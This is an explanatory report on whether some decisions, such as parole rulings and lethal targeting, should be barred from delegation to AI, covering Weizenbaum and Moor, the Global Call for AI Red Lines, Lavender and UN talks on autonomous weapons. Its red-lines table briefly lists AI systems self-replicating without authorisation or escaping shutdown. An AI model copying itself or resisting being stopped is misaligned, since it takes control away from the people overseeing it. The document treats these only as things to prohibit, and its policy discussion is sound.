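# No-go zones for AI: whether some decisions should never be delegated to machines

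## The question and its first two answers

A no-go zone for artificial intelligence (AI), or absolute limit, is a kind of decision or use from which AI is barred, however well it performs. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have proposed such zones in areas including killing in war, the launch of nuclear weapons, criminal sentencing and psychiatric care. Their opponents may agree that a machine should not do these jobs today, but they want every limit to depend on how well the machine performs and on the consequences of using it. The disagreement dates back to the 1970s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1976) argued that some decisions should never be given to a computer. The philosopher James Moor (1979) replied in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* that nearly all such questions cannot be settled without evidence.

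### A parole decision under different rules

A parole board decides whether a prisoner may leave prison before the sentence ends. Suppose the board has a program that reads the prisoner's file and estimates the chance of a new offence. Lawmakers could write quite different rules for this program, and people tend to call several of them "bans".

An absolute limit would permanently bar the program from making the parole decision. A conditional limit would bar it only until it met stated conditions, such as making fewer mistakes than the board in an independent trial. While the program performs poorly, both limits have the same effect, so it can be hard to tell which one someone favours. One way to find out is to ask whether they would still object to a program that never erred. Those who would still object have a performance-independent reason, while those who would not have a performance-dependent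 one, which disappears once the program is good enough.

Both rules concern delegation, which means giving a system the power to decide. In decision support, by contrast, the board reads the program's estimate, hears the prisoner and makes the decision itself. A no-go zone for parole decisions would not by itself stop the board from using the estimate.

Lawmakers could also let the program decide and require an official to review the result. This falls well short of an absolute limit, because the program may still decide almost every case in practice. An official with two minutes per file, no access to the prisoner and no authority to order further inquiries can review the result only nominally. Even an official with plenty of time may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. If no person takes a real part, the decision is solely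 automated, even if an official signs it. Meaningful human control requires a person with enough knowledge, time and authority to direct what the system does and to answer for it.

Another arrangement, asymmetric delegation, lets the program grant parole but allows only the board to refuse it. It appeals to people who worry mainly about what a machine may take away from someone.

### Weizenbaum's claim

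Weizenbaum made his case in *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the passage that Moor later quoted, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, if only in the way that a very sophisticated coin toss can. He accepted that some of the results may even be "correct" (the quotation marks are his), but objected that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He called it "a monstrous obscenity" to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer.

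Weizenbaum based this on the premise that any intelligence a computer acquires, by whatever means, must remain alien to authentic human concerns. He compared the computer to an outsider making decisions in a foreign culture on grounds that do not fit the setting. Just Tech's entry on *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes the book's distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computational activity that people could eventually program, while choosing comes from judgment, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Weizenbaum thought computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, so important decisions should stay with people.

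The board and the program might both decide to release the same prisoner. The board members decide after listening to her account of the crime and coming to believe that she has changed. The program combines her age, her earlier convictions and the years she has served. In Weizenbaum's view, the program's decision is defective even though the outcome is the same, and no test of its accuracy could change that.

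The quoted passage does not really explain why nobody should accept such bases. Perhaps decisions made on alien grounds eventually turn out badly, in which case the objection is about performance. Or perhaps the state owes a prisoner a decision by someone who can grasp what losing a year means, in which case the objection applies even to a program that makes no mistakes. The words "always and necessarily" and the concession about correct results fit this second, stronger claim better. The comparison with an outsider makes the argument less clear, because people usually object that outsiders get things wrong, and Moor criticized the argument on that point.

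### Deciding, and having the power to decide

Moor taught at Dartmouth College. He edited the journal *Minds and Machines* from 2001 to 2010, according to Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing* (2024). He begins his 1979 paper by questioning whether computers make decisions at all.

Moor distinguished two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means only selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes finding out which options exist and evaluating them, then choosing on that basis. Moor used Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program to answer the possible objection that computers decide only in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does. Samuel had estimated that a complete search of the game would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves and take 10<sup>21</sup>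 centuries, so the program looked only a few moves ahead. It scored each resulting position with a polynomial whose terms represented features of the board, and it adjusted the weights of those terms over many games, some of them against itself. It eventually beat a champion. Moor considered this decision making in the broad sense. He thought the absence of consciousness made no difference, since drivers in heavy traffic make complex decisions while thinking about something else.

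Another objection is that the people who use computers make the decisions, not the computers. Moor thought this confused the ability to decide with the power to decide, which requires being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power to, through an election under the Constitution. Voters use a president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Likewise, a computer makes the decisions that people have given it the authority to make, and Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control".

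In parole, the ability to assess prisoners is separate from the power to release them. A retired judge may assess prisoners better than anyone on the board but cannot release any of them, while a mediocre program could release hundreds if a statute gave it the power. An absolute limit on delegating decisions to machines restricts their power, however capable they are.

### How to judge a computer's competence

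Moor then asked how well computers could decide, setting aside any machine that might count as a person. Computers have some firm logical limits. For example, no universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt. But people seem to face that limit too, so it is no reason to prefer them. The relevant comparison is between computers and human beings at a given task. Moor held that this is an empirical question, on which people can gather evidence, and that for most intellectual activities the answer was still unknown. He therefore thought that neither the optimists nor the pessimists of his day had the evidence for their views. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced in 1958 that machines would, in the visible future, handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, while the philosopher Hubert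 Dreyfus thought further significant progress extremely unlikely.

What counts as evidence depends on the decision. When standards are clear, anyone can classify each decision, or each series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. A bet on a horse either wins or loses, so a bettor who keeps picking winners need not explain how. When standards are fuzzy, decisions are harder to classify. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but a colleague can examine the reasons for each grade. As standards get fuzzier, a track record shows less, so we have to rely more on justifications.

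MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, was Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards. It prompted a physician for laboratory results, allergies, kidney and liver function and the site of an infection, then recommended antimicrobial drugs. It drew on more than 200 rules, each linking a set of preconditions to a conclusion, and could cite them to explain its advice. Experts sometimes disagreed about the right therapy. In a preliminary evaluation, they found 75% of the program's recommendations acceptable.

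Parole falls between the two kinds of standard. It is fairly clear whether a released prisoner commits another crime, but not whether the board was right to keep somebody inside, since nobody sees what that person would have done outside. Whether a prisoner has served long enough is fuzzier still. A good forecasting record would therefore establish only part of the competence that the job requires, and the system's reasons would have to establish the rest. MYCIN makes this argument look a little stronger than it is, because its explanations reported the rules it had actually applied. A persuasive justification is weaker evidence when a system composes it separately from the process that produced its decision.

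Moor replied that Weizenbaum's outsider argument confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A physician from elsewhere may treat a community better than anyone in it, and a computer may be very good at making decisions about bacterial infections even though it never catches one. He also thought "bases" could mean either the computer's internal workings or the justifications it could offer, and that Weizenbaum had not shown that either was necessarily unacceptable. A computer may never support a ruling with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, but Moor saw nothing that made this impossible.

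This refutes Weizenbaum's argument as a claim about competence. It is less effective against the stronger claim that a prisoner should have her case decided by someone who can understand what is at stake for her. Printing out a superb theory of justice would not meet that demand. Neither Moor nor Weizenbaum settled whether the demand is right.

Moor's empiricism also led him to argue that people should not accept "the computer says so" as a reason until someone has rigorously tested the computer. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only listed the 20% of staff with the least seniority.

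### Three dubious maxims and one limit

Perhaps computers should not make certain decisions, even if they would make them competently. Moor considered three general rules that would prohibit this and rejected all three.

- *Computers should never make any decision that humans want to make.* People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that chose which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion. But if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many lives, Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even against the wishes of people who would like to do so themselves.
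- *Computers should never make any decision that humans can make more competently.* Some factory work and prolonged space travel are so boring or dangerous that sparing people the experience may be worth some loss of competence.
- *Computers should never make any decision that humans cannot override.* He thought this the most reasonable of the three. Against it he imagined computers that drive far more safely than people, with accidents soaring whenever a human takes over. There would then be a good case for removing the override. Driverless cars have since made this more than a thought experiment.

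He replaced them with an instrumental view, which holds that we should let a computer decide where doing so better promotes our values, and that we should consider the consequences of using it as well as its competence. Applied to parole, this view sets a conditional limit on delegation. If board members who overrode a tested program mostly made matters worse, their right to override it would be in question.

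Moor did keep one absolute limit. Computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. His examples were human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. We judge every other decision by these standards, and by definition there are no further goals by which to judge the standards themselves. People want computers to work for human ends, so they should not let computers replace those ends, for instance by promoting computer welfare at the expense of human welfare.

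Moor's account of competence explains why this limit is absolute. Testing a decision maker requires a standard, clear or fuzzy, and there is no further standard for testing the choice of ultimate standards. No test could therefore show that a machine was competent to make that choice. Moor thought the restriction was minor, because basic values stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them.

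He worried more about responsibility. The computers he had in mind cause things to happen, but they are not morally or legally responsible, and "one cannot sue a computer". For Moor, the remedy therefore lay with the people who delegate, who have a continuing duty to ask what a computer is competent to do, how anyone has demonstrated it, and why using it serves our values better than using a person. Economic pressure can lead them to neglect that duty. Later writers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the choice.

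### Can people keep values out of the machine?

Nearly half a century later, Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objected that Moor's one limit is impossible to follow because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined in computer decision making.

The parole program shows how much force the objection can have. Let *p* be the chance that a prisoner offends again if released, *H* the harm of a new offence, and *W* the wrong of holding someone who would have stayed out of trouble. On a simple model, release has an expected cost of *pH* and detention an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. The program should release when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as

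*p* < *W* / (*W* + *H*).

If a new offence is nine times as bad as a needless detention, the cut-off is 10%. If it is three times as bad, the cut-off is 25%. A prisoner with an estimated risk of 15% would be detained under the first weighting and released under the second. No amount of data about reoffending can determine the ratio of *H* to *W*, because the ratio expresses a priority between public safety and personal liberty. The program cannot produce a yes or a no without that ratio.

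A legislature could set the ratio after open debate, and the program would then apply a human priority without breaching Moor's limit. But developers could also train the program on the board's past decisions, and it would then reproduce a weighting that nobody ever stated. Or they could pick a convenient cut-off without noticing that it was a moral choice. Some conflicts also arise only in individual cases, such as when a dying prisoner remains dangerous and compassion conflicts with safety in a way that no one had ranked beforehand.

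The philosopher Alex John London made a related point in the abstract of a talk announced in Robohub's *From Automation to Autonomy and the Ubiquity of Moral Decision Making* (2018), arguing that in an important sense all decisions are moral decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cites another philosopher, Peter-Paul Verbeek, who describes technologies as "active mediators" of human action, with search engines as an example, since the order of results influences what people see.

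Whether Moor's limit is defensible depends on how broadly he meant "priorities". On a narrow reading, the rule forbids people to let a machine draw up or revise the list of ultimate ends. Johnson's objection does not defeat this version, because a parole program with a 10% cut-off does not abolish liberty as a value. But this version forbids almost nothing, and Weizenbaum's judge and psychiatrist could both hand their work to machines. On a broad reading, the rule forbids people to let a machine settle any trade-off between basic values. This would cover parole, but also the medical computer and the self-driving car that Moor was ready to accept, since treatment trades longer life against pain and driving trades speed against safety. His remark that basic values rarely change does not help, because the priorities among them change with every argument about crime.

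The most defensible claim left is that people have a duty to find the value judgments inside a system, make them openly and keep checking them. This duty is worthwhile, but it does not permanently reserve any class of decision for humans. Anyone who wants a no-go zone covering the decisions of judges or psychiatrists therefore needs another argument, and later writers have proposed more general tests.

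### The red lines proposed today

Most current proposals start from danger. The best-known is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organise it. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports more than 200 individual signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, and 70 organisations. The signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

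The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It offers ten examples but endorses no specific line. The right-hand column below shows which of them reserve a decision for humans.

| Example | What it would prohibit | Does it reserve a decision to people? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Yes |
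| Lethal autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear human accountability | Yes |
| Mass surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance | In part: a score can settle how officials treat someone, but the watching is objectionable whoever decides |
| Human impersonation | Systems that pass as human without disclosure | No: deception |
| Children's safety | Abuse material and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | No: abuse |
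| Superhuman persuasion | Mass manipulation by systems that out-persuade human experts | No: manipulation |
| Malicious cyber use | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | No: attack |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Systems that help people develop such weapons | No: misuse |
| Self-replication | Systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation | In part: people keep the authorisation |
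| Termination principle | Systems that nobody can shut down at once after losing control of them | In part: people keep the power to stop the system |

Only the two military examples are plainly about delegated decisions. The wording on weapons is an absolute limit on delegation, though it may look conditional, because it sets no level of accuracy at which a weapon may select and kill people unsupervised. A list from the World Economic Forum (2025) is looser. It rules out autonomous physical harm to humans "except (possibly)" in authorised settings such as regulated military applications, so it leaves open the case that the campaigners most want prohibited.

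The termination principle resembles the third maxim that Moor rejected, but it is probably compatible with his position. In his example, a passenger loses the power to overrule a particular driving decision, but an authority could still switch off a whole fleet.

No example on the list deals with courts or psychiatry, which were Weizenbaum's own cases. The organisers report that the same six domains came up at every workshop they held after the launch: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) does have a heading for justice and human rights, and another for autonomous control of critical infrastructure. The campaign's omission may be partly tactical. It presents red lines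 as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, and rival governments share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, whereas a parole decision made by software in one country does not threaten other countries. In the LessWrong discussion *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a commenter who appears to be one of the organisers said that "losing meaningful human control" had been chosen as a concept concrete enough for policymakers.

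Governments have so far moved more towards testing and standards than towards prohibitions. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment, common standards and a possible new institution under the United Nations, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Their statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The next day Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 24 November, about five weeks before the campaign's deadline, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that the head of the United Nations had made a new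 appeal for safety safeguards, with a timetable that runs well into 2027.

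## Weapons that choose their own targets

Governments have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, one of the two military examples on the Global Call's list. In Geneva in November 2026, they again failed to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Campaigners give several reasons for prohibiting these weapons, but only some would apply to a weapon that never made a mistake.

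### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which has a mandate to promote the law of war, used much the same definition in a March paper. The weapon needs sensors to collect information about its surroundings and a target profile that describes what to hit in terms the sensors can detect, such as the shape of a tank, the heat of an engine or the signal of a radar. It strikes when the sensor readings match the profile.

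Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle a valley for two hours and attack a vehicle that matches the profile of an armoured vehicle. She chooses the valley, the two hours and the profile, but the drone's sensors and the profile determine which vehicle it hits and when, and she may not find out until afterwards. The drone could kill a farmer who drives a tracked digger into the valley if the digger matches the profile closely enough.

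None of this requires AI, as the Turkish news channel Anews pointed out in an explainer on the Geneva talks. A buried mine has a pressure sensor, and its crude target profile is anything heavy enough to set it off. Some air-defence systems fire at whatever matches the profile of an incoming missile. AI allows more elaborate profiles, such as a person carrying a rifle, but it can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

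Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense. A pilot may fly one remotely, watch the video and decide whether to fire. The "last-mile" drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are closer to the boundary, because AI takes over the steering during the final approach, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). A person still chooses the target if the pilot picks out a particular truck and the software only follows it, but not if the software may switch to another truck on arrival.

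It is unclear how often armies already use fully autonomous weapons against people. Russia has reportedly used such drones to deadly effect in Ukraine, according to *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*, an AFP report in The Times of Israel. Activists told the Associated Press, in a report published by WFTV, that armed drones capable of striking independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. Outsiders can seldom check such claims, because a drone's wreckage may reveal what its software could do but not whether a person approved its last strike.

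### Lavender and the recommendation of targets

Software can also recommend targets to people who then decide whether to attack them, which is nominally decision support. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described it in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

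According to these officers, Lavender scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point in the first weeks of the war, it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% were correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

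At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong to either group. That rate covers only mistakes about membership, not mistakes about where a person was when the bomb fell or who was with him.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and no outside body has been able to check the review times or the sample. But in both accounts a person came between the list and the bombing, so Lavender was not an autonomous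 weapon, and the dispute is over whether that person took a real part in the decision.

A ban that covered only autonomous weapons would therefore not apply to Lavender. If the officers' account is accurate, their review was nominal, and the men on the list had little more protection than if a drone had worked through the names by itself.

### Can a machine make the judgements that the law requires?

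One common argument for a ban concerns whether machines can competently make the judgements that the law of war requires of attackers. There are at least three kinds. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The United Nations expert group on these weapons accepted in its 2023 report that control over them is needed to comply with these rules, as the ICRC noted in a submission to the Secretary-General.

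Distinction is harder than recognising objects. A soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands is no longer a lawful target, and neither is one too badly wounded to fight. A civilian is a lawful target while taking a direct part in the fighting, but not merely for carrying a hunting rifle. To tell these people apart, an attacker often has to understand what they are trying to do.

Proportionality is even harder to judge. If the drone over the valley finds a real tank parked beside a clinic with twelve patients inside, the value of destroying the tank depends on what both armies plan to do that afternoon, and the commander's plans may have changed since the launch. There is also no official rule for how many patients' deaths destroying a tank would justify. The standard is fuzzy, in Moor's terms, so a track record can establish only part of a system's competence.

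The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known reply in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that would block any lethal action that did not satisfy constraints drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. He expected that robots, though imperfect, could eventually behave better than soldiers, because a robot does not have to fire first to protect itself and will not shoot out of panic or revenge. He cited a survey by the Army's medical service of American troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth said that they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily.

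Arkin was right to compare machines with real soldiers rather than ideal ones. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told AFP that people tolerate technology's mistakes in everyday life, but that a mistake on the battlefield can be a matter of life or death, as Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported. A frightened conscript's mistakes can also be a matter of life or death, so the two should be compared by how many mistakes each makes and how bad those mistakes are.

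There are still reasons to be cautious about Arkin's forecast. A panicking soldier endangers the people in front of him, but a fault in a target profile could recur in every drone that carries it. Enemies will also study the profile and try to fool the system, for example by making military trucks look like ambulances, or by making an ambulance look like a target to cause outrage. A system that does well in trials could then fail against people trying to make it fail. Armies rarely publish the data outsiders would need to judge any of this.

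These are all reasons to wait for evidence, and they would no longer apply if it arrived. Arkin himself supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet a suitable standard, but he opposed a ban. In this report's terms, he wanted a conditional limit, and the argument from competence does not justify anything stronger.

Proportionality requires a value judgement that no test can settle, such as how many patients a tank is worth, but officers could set that ratio in advance, just as a legislature could set the cut-off for parole. The ratios people choose are not necessarily humane. Abraham's sources said that the army had permitted strikes on junior militants even when officers expected each strike to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians. If that is true, leaving the value judgement to people did not protect those civilians.

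### Who answers for the deaths?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they assume one of them controls it. Matthias argued that this assumption fails for machines that keep learning while in use. Such a machine changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. Since they lack control, blaming them would be unjust. He thought society would have to either stop using these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

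Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considered three candidates to hold responsible in the pilot's place.

- *The programmers* may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. If the system is really autonomous, blaming them for its choices is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
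- *The commanding officer* accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out. But the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less her orders determine what it attacks, and the less fair it is to blame her.
- *The machine* cannot be a proper object of punishment, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths in it. He concluded that using weapons that choose their own targets would be unethical.

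The usual reply is that commanders remain responsible. We can blame an officer for choosing to release a weapon without knowing what it will do, even if she did not foresee the particular deaths. We already blame people who leave a dangerous dog loose near a school. Legislators could reduce the gap in responsibility by deciding beforehand who must answer for a weapon. A state also owes reparation for violations by its armed forces, whether or not a court finds any individual guilty.

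This reply works better for reckless commanders than for careful ones. Suppose the commander had good reason to think a valley was empty of civilians and sent in a drone that had passed thousands of tests, and it killed a family. Courts generally convict people of war crimes for what they intended or knew, and in some cases for recklessness, and none of these may apply to her. A legislature could still make her liable, but it would be punishing someone who had done nothing wrong. So the gap is real for some deaths. It also exists when a hidden fault sends a guided missile astray, and most people call that a terrible accident, not a reason to ban guided missiles.

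The responsibility gap comes from a machine's unpredictable mistakes, so it closes as those mistakes disappear. A perfect drone would cause no unlawful deaths, and the commander could answer for the lawful ones because she sent it to cause them. Sparrow's supporters might insist that a person must choose each death individually, but that objection is about how the victims die and doesn't depend on nobody being responsible.

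### The argument from dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) made that complaint in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, where he compared killing in war with punishment by a court. A defendant is entitled to have people hear and weigh his case, so a correct verdict is not enough to make his treatment just. Asaro argued that taking a life likewise requires a human being to deliberate about whether to take it, and that people therefore have a duty not to give a machine the authority to kill.

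In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to pause the development and use of lethal autonomous robots. He wrote that if letting machines decide whom to kill is wrong in itself, no level of technical competence could justify using them. In later work he relied heavily on dignity, arguing that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to its humanity, and that the machine kills him because he matches a set of values in its memory.

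Diplomats have since adopted much of this language. In a 2023 joint appeal quoted in *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric Egger called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". An ICRC expert spoke of weapons that reduce human life to data, algorithms and sensors, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The clearest statement that competence is irrelevant came in 2023, when delegates to a UN committee heard that an algorithm might be able to determine what is legal but could never determine what is ethical, as the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records.

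One objection to the dignity argument is that artillery and mines also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner firing at a position 20 kilometres away does not know who is there and does not deliberate about any of them. If dignity requires somebody to consider each person, then most killing in modern war violates it, not just killing by autonomous weapons.

Defenders of the argument can answer that a commander has at least decided on the artillery strike. She believes that enemy soldiers are at that position now and judges that killing them is justified. With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes that judgement about the people who die. The comparison with mines is less helpful to critics than it appears, because most states have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. States banned them mainly because they harm civilians, often long after a war, but Heyns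 thought the ban also reflected some of the same discomfort with leaving a death to a device.

The difference between artillery and autonomous weapons can be very small, however. Suppose a commander knows that the only people in a valley are an enemy company preparing to attack. She could shell them all, or she could send a drone programmed to attack anyone who fits the profile of an armed soldier. Either way, she has made a judgement about the company but not about any individual in it. It is hard to see why using the drone would violate the soldiers' dignity if shelling them would not. The argument is much more convincing against a drone that spends weeks searching a city for men of a certain description, since nobody can know at launch whom it will find.

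An absolute limit could also mean more civilian deaths. If autonomous weapons would kill 50 civilians in a campaign in which soldiers would kill 100, someone who wants an absolute limit has to accept 50 more deaths so that humans make the decisions. Many of the villagers would presumably prefer the machines. Defenders of the limit could reply that the villagers may waive only their own claim to a human decision, or that soldiers protect civilians by being able to refuse orders, which a casualty count for one campaign doesn't capture. The second reply has some force, but it appeals to consequences, which the argument for an absolute limit was supposed to do without.

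If the argument from dignity is sound, it applies to more than autonomous weapons. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has not deliberated about the man in any sense Asaro would recognise. So anyone who accepts the argument should object to Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, for the same reason.

Of the three arguments, only the one from dignity would still apply to a weapon that never struck an unlawful target. But it is probably not strong enough to rule out every use of such a weapon against soldiers.

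Another objection would remain even if autonomous weapons were perfectly accurate. They are fairly cheap to make, so armies could multiply them quickly, campaigners told AFP. The United Nations human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could get hold of weapons that target people, according to Anews. Greater accuracy makes such a weapon more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to murder journalists. A ruler with enough drones would not need soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. This argument is about consequences, but they depend on who has the weapon, so better software would not prevent them. It supports stopping the production and spread of these weapons, which goes further than reserving a decision for humans.

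### The Red Cross proposal

On 12 May 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others (ICRC, 2021). The prohibitions would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to target people. For the rest, states would limit the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the situations in which armies may use the weapon. They would also require human supervisors who can step in and switch it off.

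The ban on unpredictable weapons is conditional. If engineers make a system's effects predictable enough, the ban no longer applies to it, and its users can then judge whether an attack would be lawful. The ban also closes most of the responsibility gap, because a commander who can foresee what her weapon will do can fairly be held responsible for the result.

The ban on targeting people is absolute, since no degree of accuracy would lift it. According to Qubit, Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, said a treaty should set red lines that nobody may ever cross, above all against machines targeting human beings. The ICRC has called weapons that target people "anti-personnel", the word lawyers already use for mines.

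For targets that are not people, the 2021 position suggests limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A tank or a radar station is a military objective wherever it stands, but a school becomes one only while soldiers are using it, and a weapon would need the contextual judgement that critics say machines lack to recognise that. Under these rules, a ship's automatic gun could still fire at incoming missiles. Our commander could send a drone after tanks if the valley contained no civilians, but not after riflemen.

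A drone that destroys a tank usually kills the three or four people inside, and nobody has deliberated about them. If dignity forbids a machine to kill a rifleman because he matches a profile, it is unclear why it may kill a crew because their tank matches one. The ICRC can reply that the weapon is aimed at the tank, so no sensor has reduced a person to data, but the crew still die. The distinction between people and vehicles makes better sense as a practical rule, since civilians rarely ride in tanks, but people who look like fighters are often civilians. If that is the justification, even the proposal's one absolute limit depends partly on how well machines perform.

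### How states have voted

The First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and gives every member state a vote, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The vote counts below come from the United Nations record for 2023, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* for 2024 and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* for 2025, and Excélsior for 2026. Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

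| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | The views of states and a report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the expert group's text, with a view to later negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument |

Support has stayed about the same while the request has become much stronger, but the opponents have changed. In 2023 Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, while Israel and North Korea abstained. On 29 October 2026 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining.

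The 163 states that voted for the 2026 resolution may not all want a binding treaty. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which could also be a political declaration. LB.ua reported that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty at the Geneva conference, while Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95. Fewer states, 76 in early September, supported negotiating immediately on the basis of the existing text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

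The United States opposes binding rules. In October it proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted negotiations to take one year. Russia objected to the 2023 resolution on the grounds that it would undermine the expert group in Geneva, and was then widely blamed for obstructing the talks there. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) named Russia, the United States and Israel as the main states blocking a stronger mandate, chiefly because they did not want the result to be binding. Opponents of a treaty can point out that the existing law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Campaigners suspect that countries developing such weapons simply want to avoid restrictions.

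China says it would support a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a position the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde called calculated ambiguity. Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least willing to accept one, according to LB.ua, even though its industry is working on autonomous drone swarms.

### Geneva, November 2026

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a single draft from 2024. On 5 September 2026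 the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 states had agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

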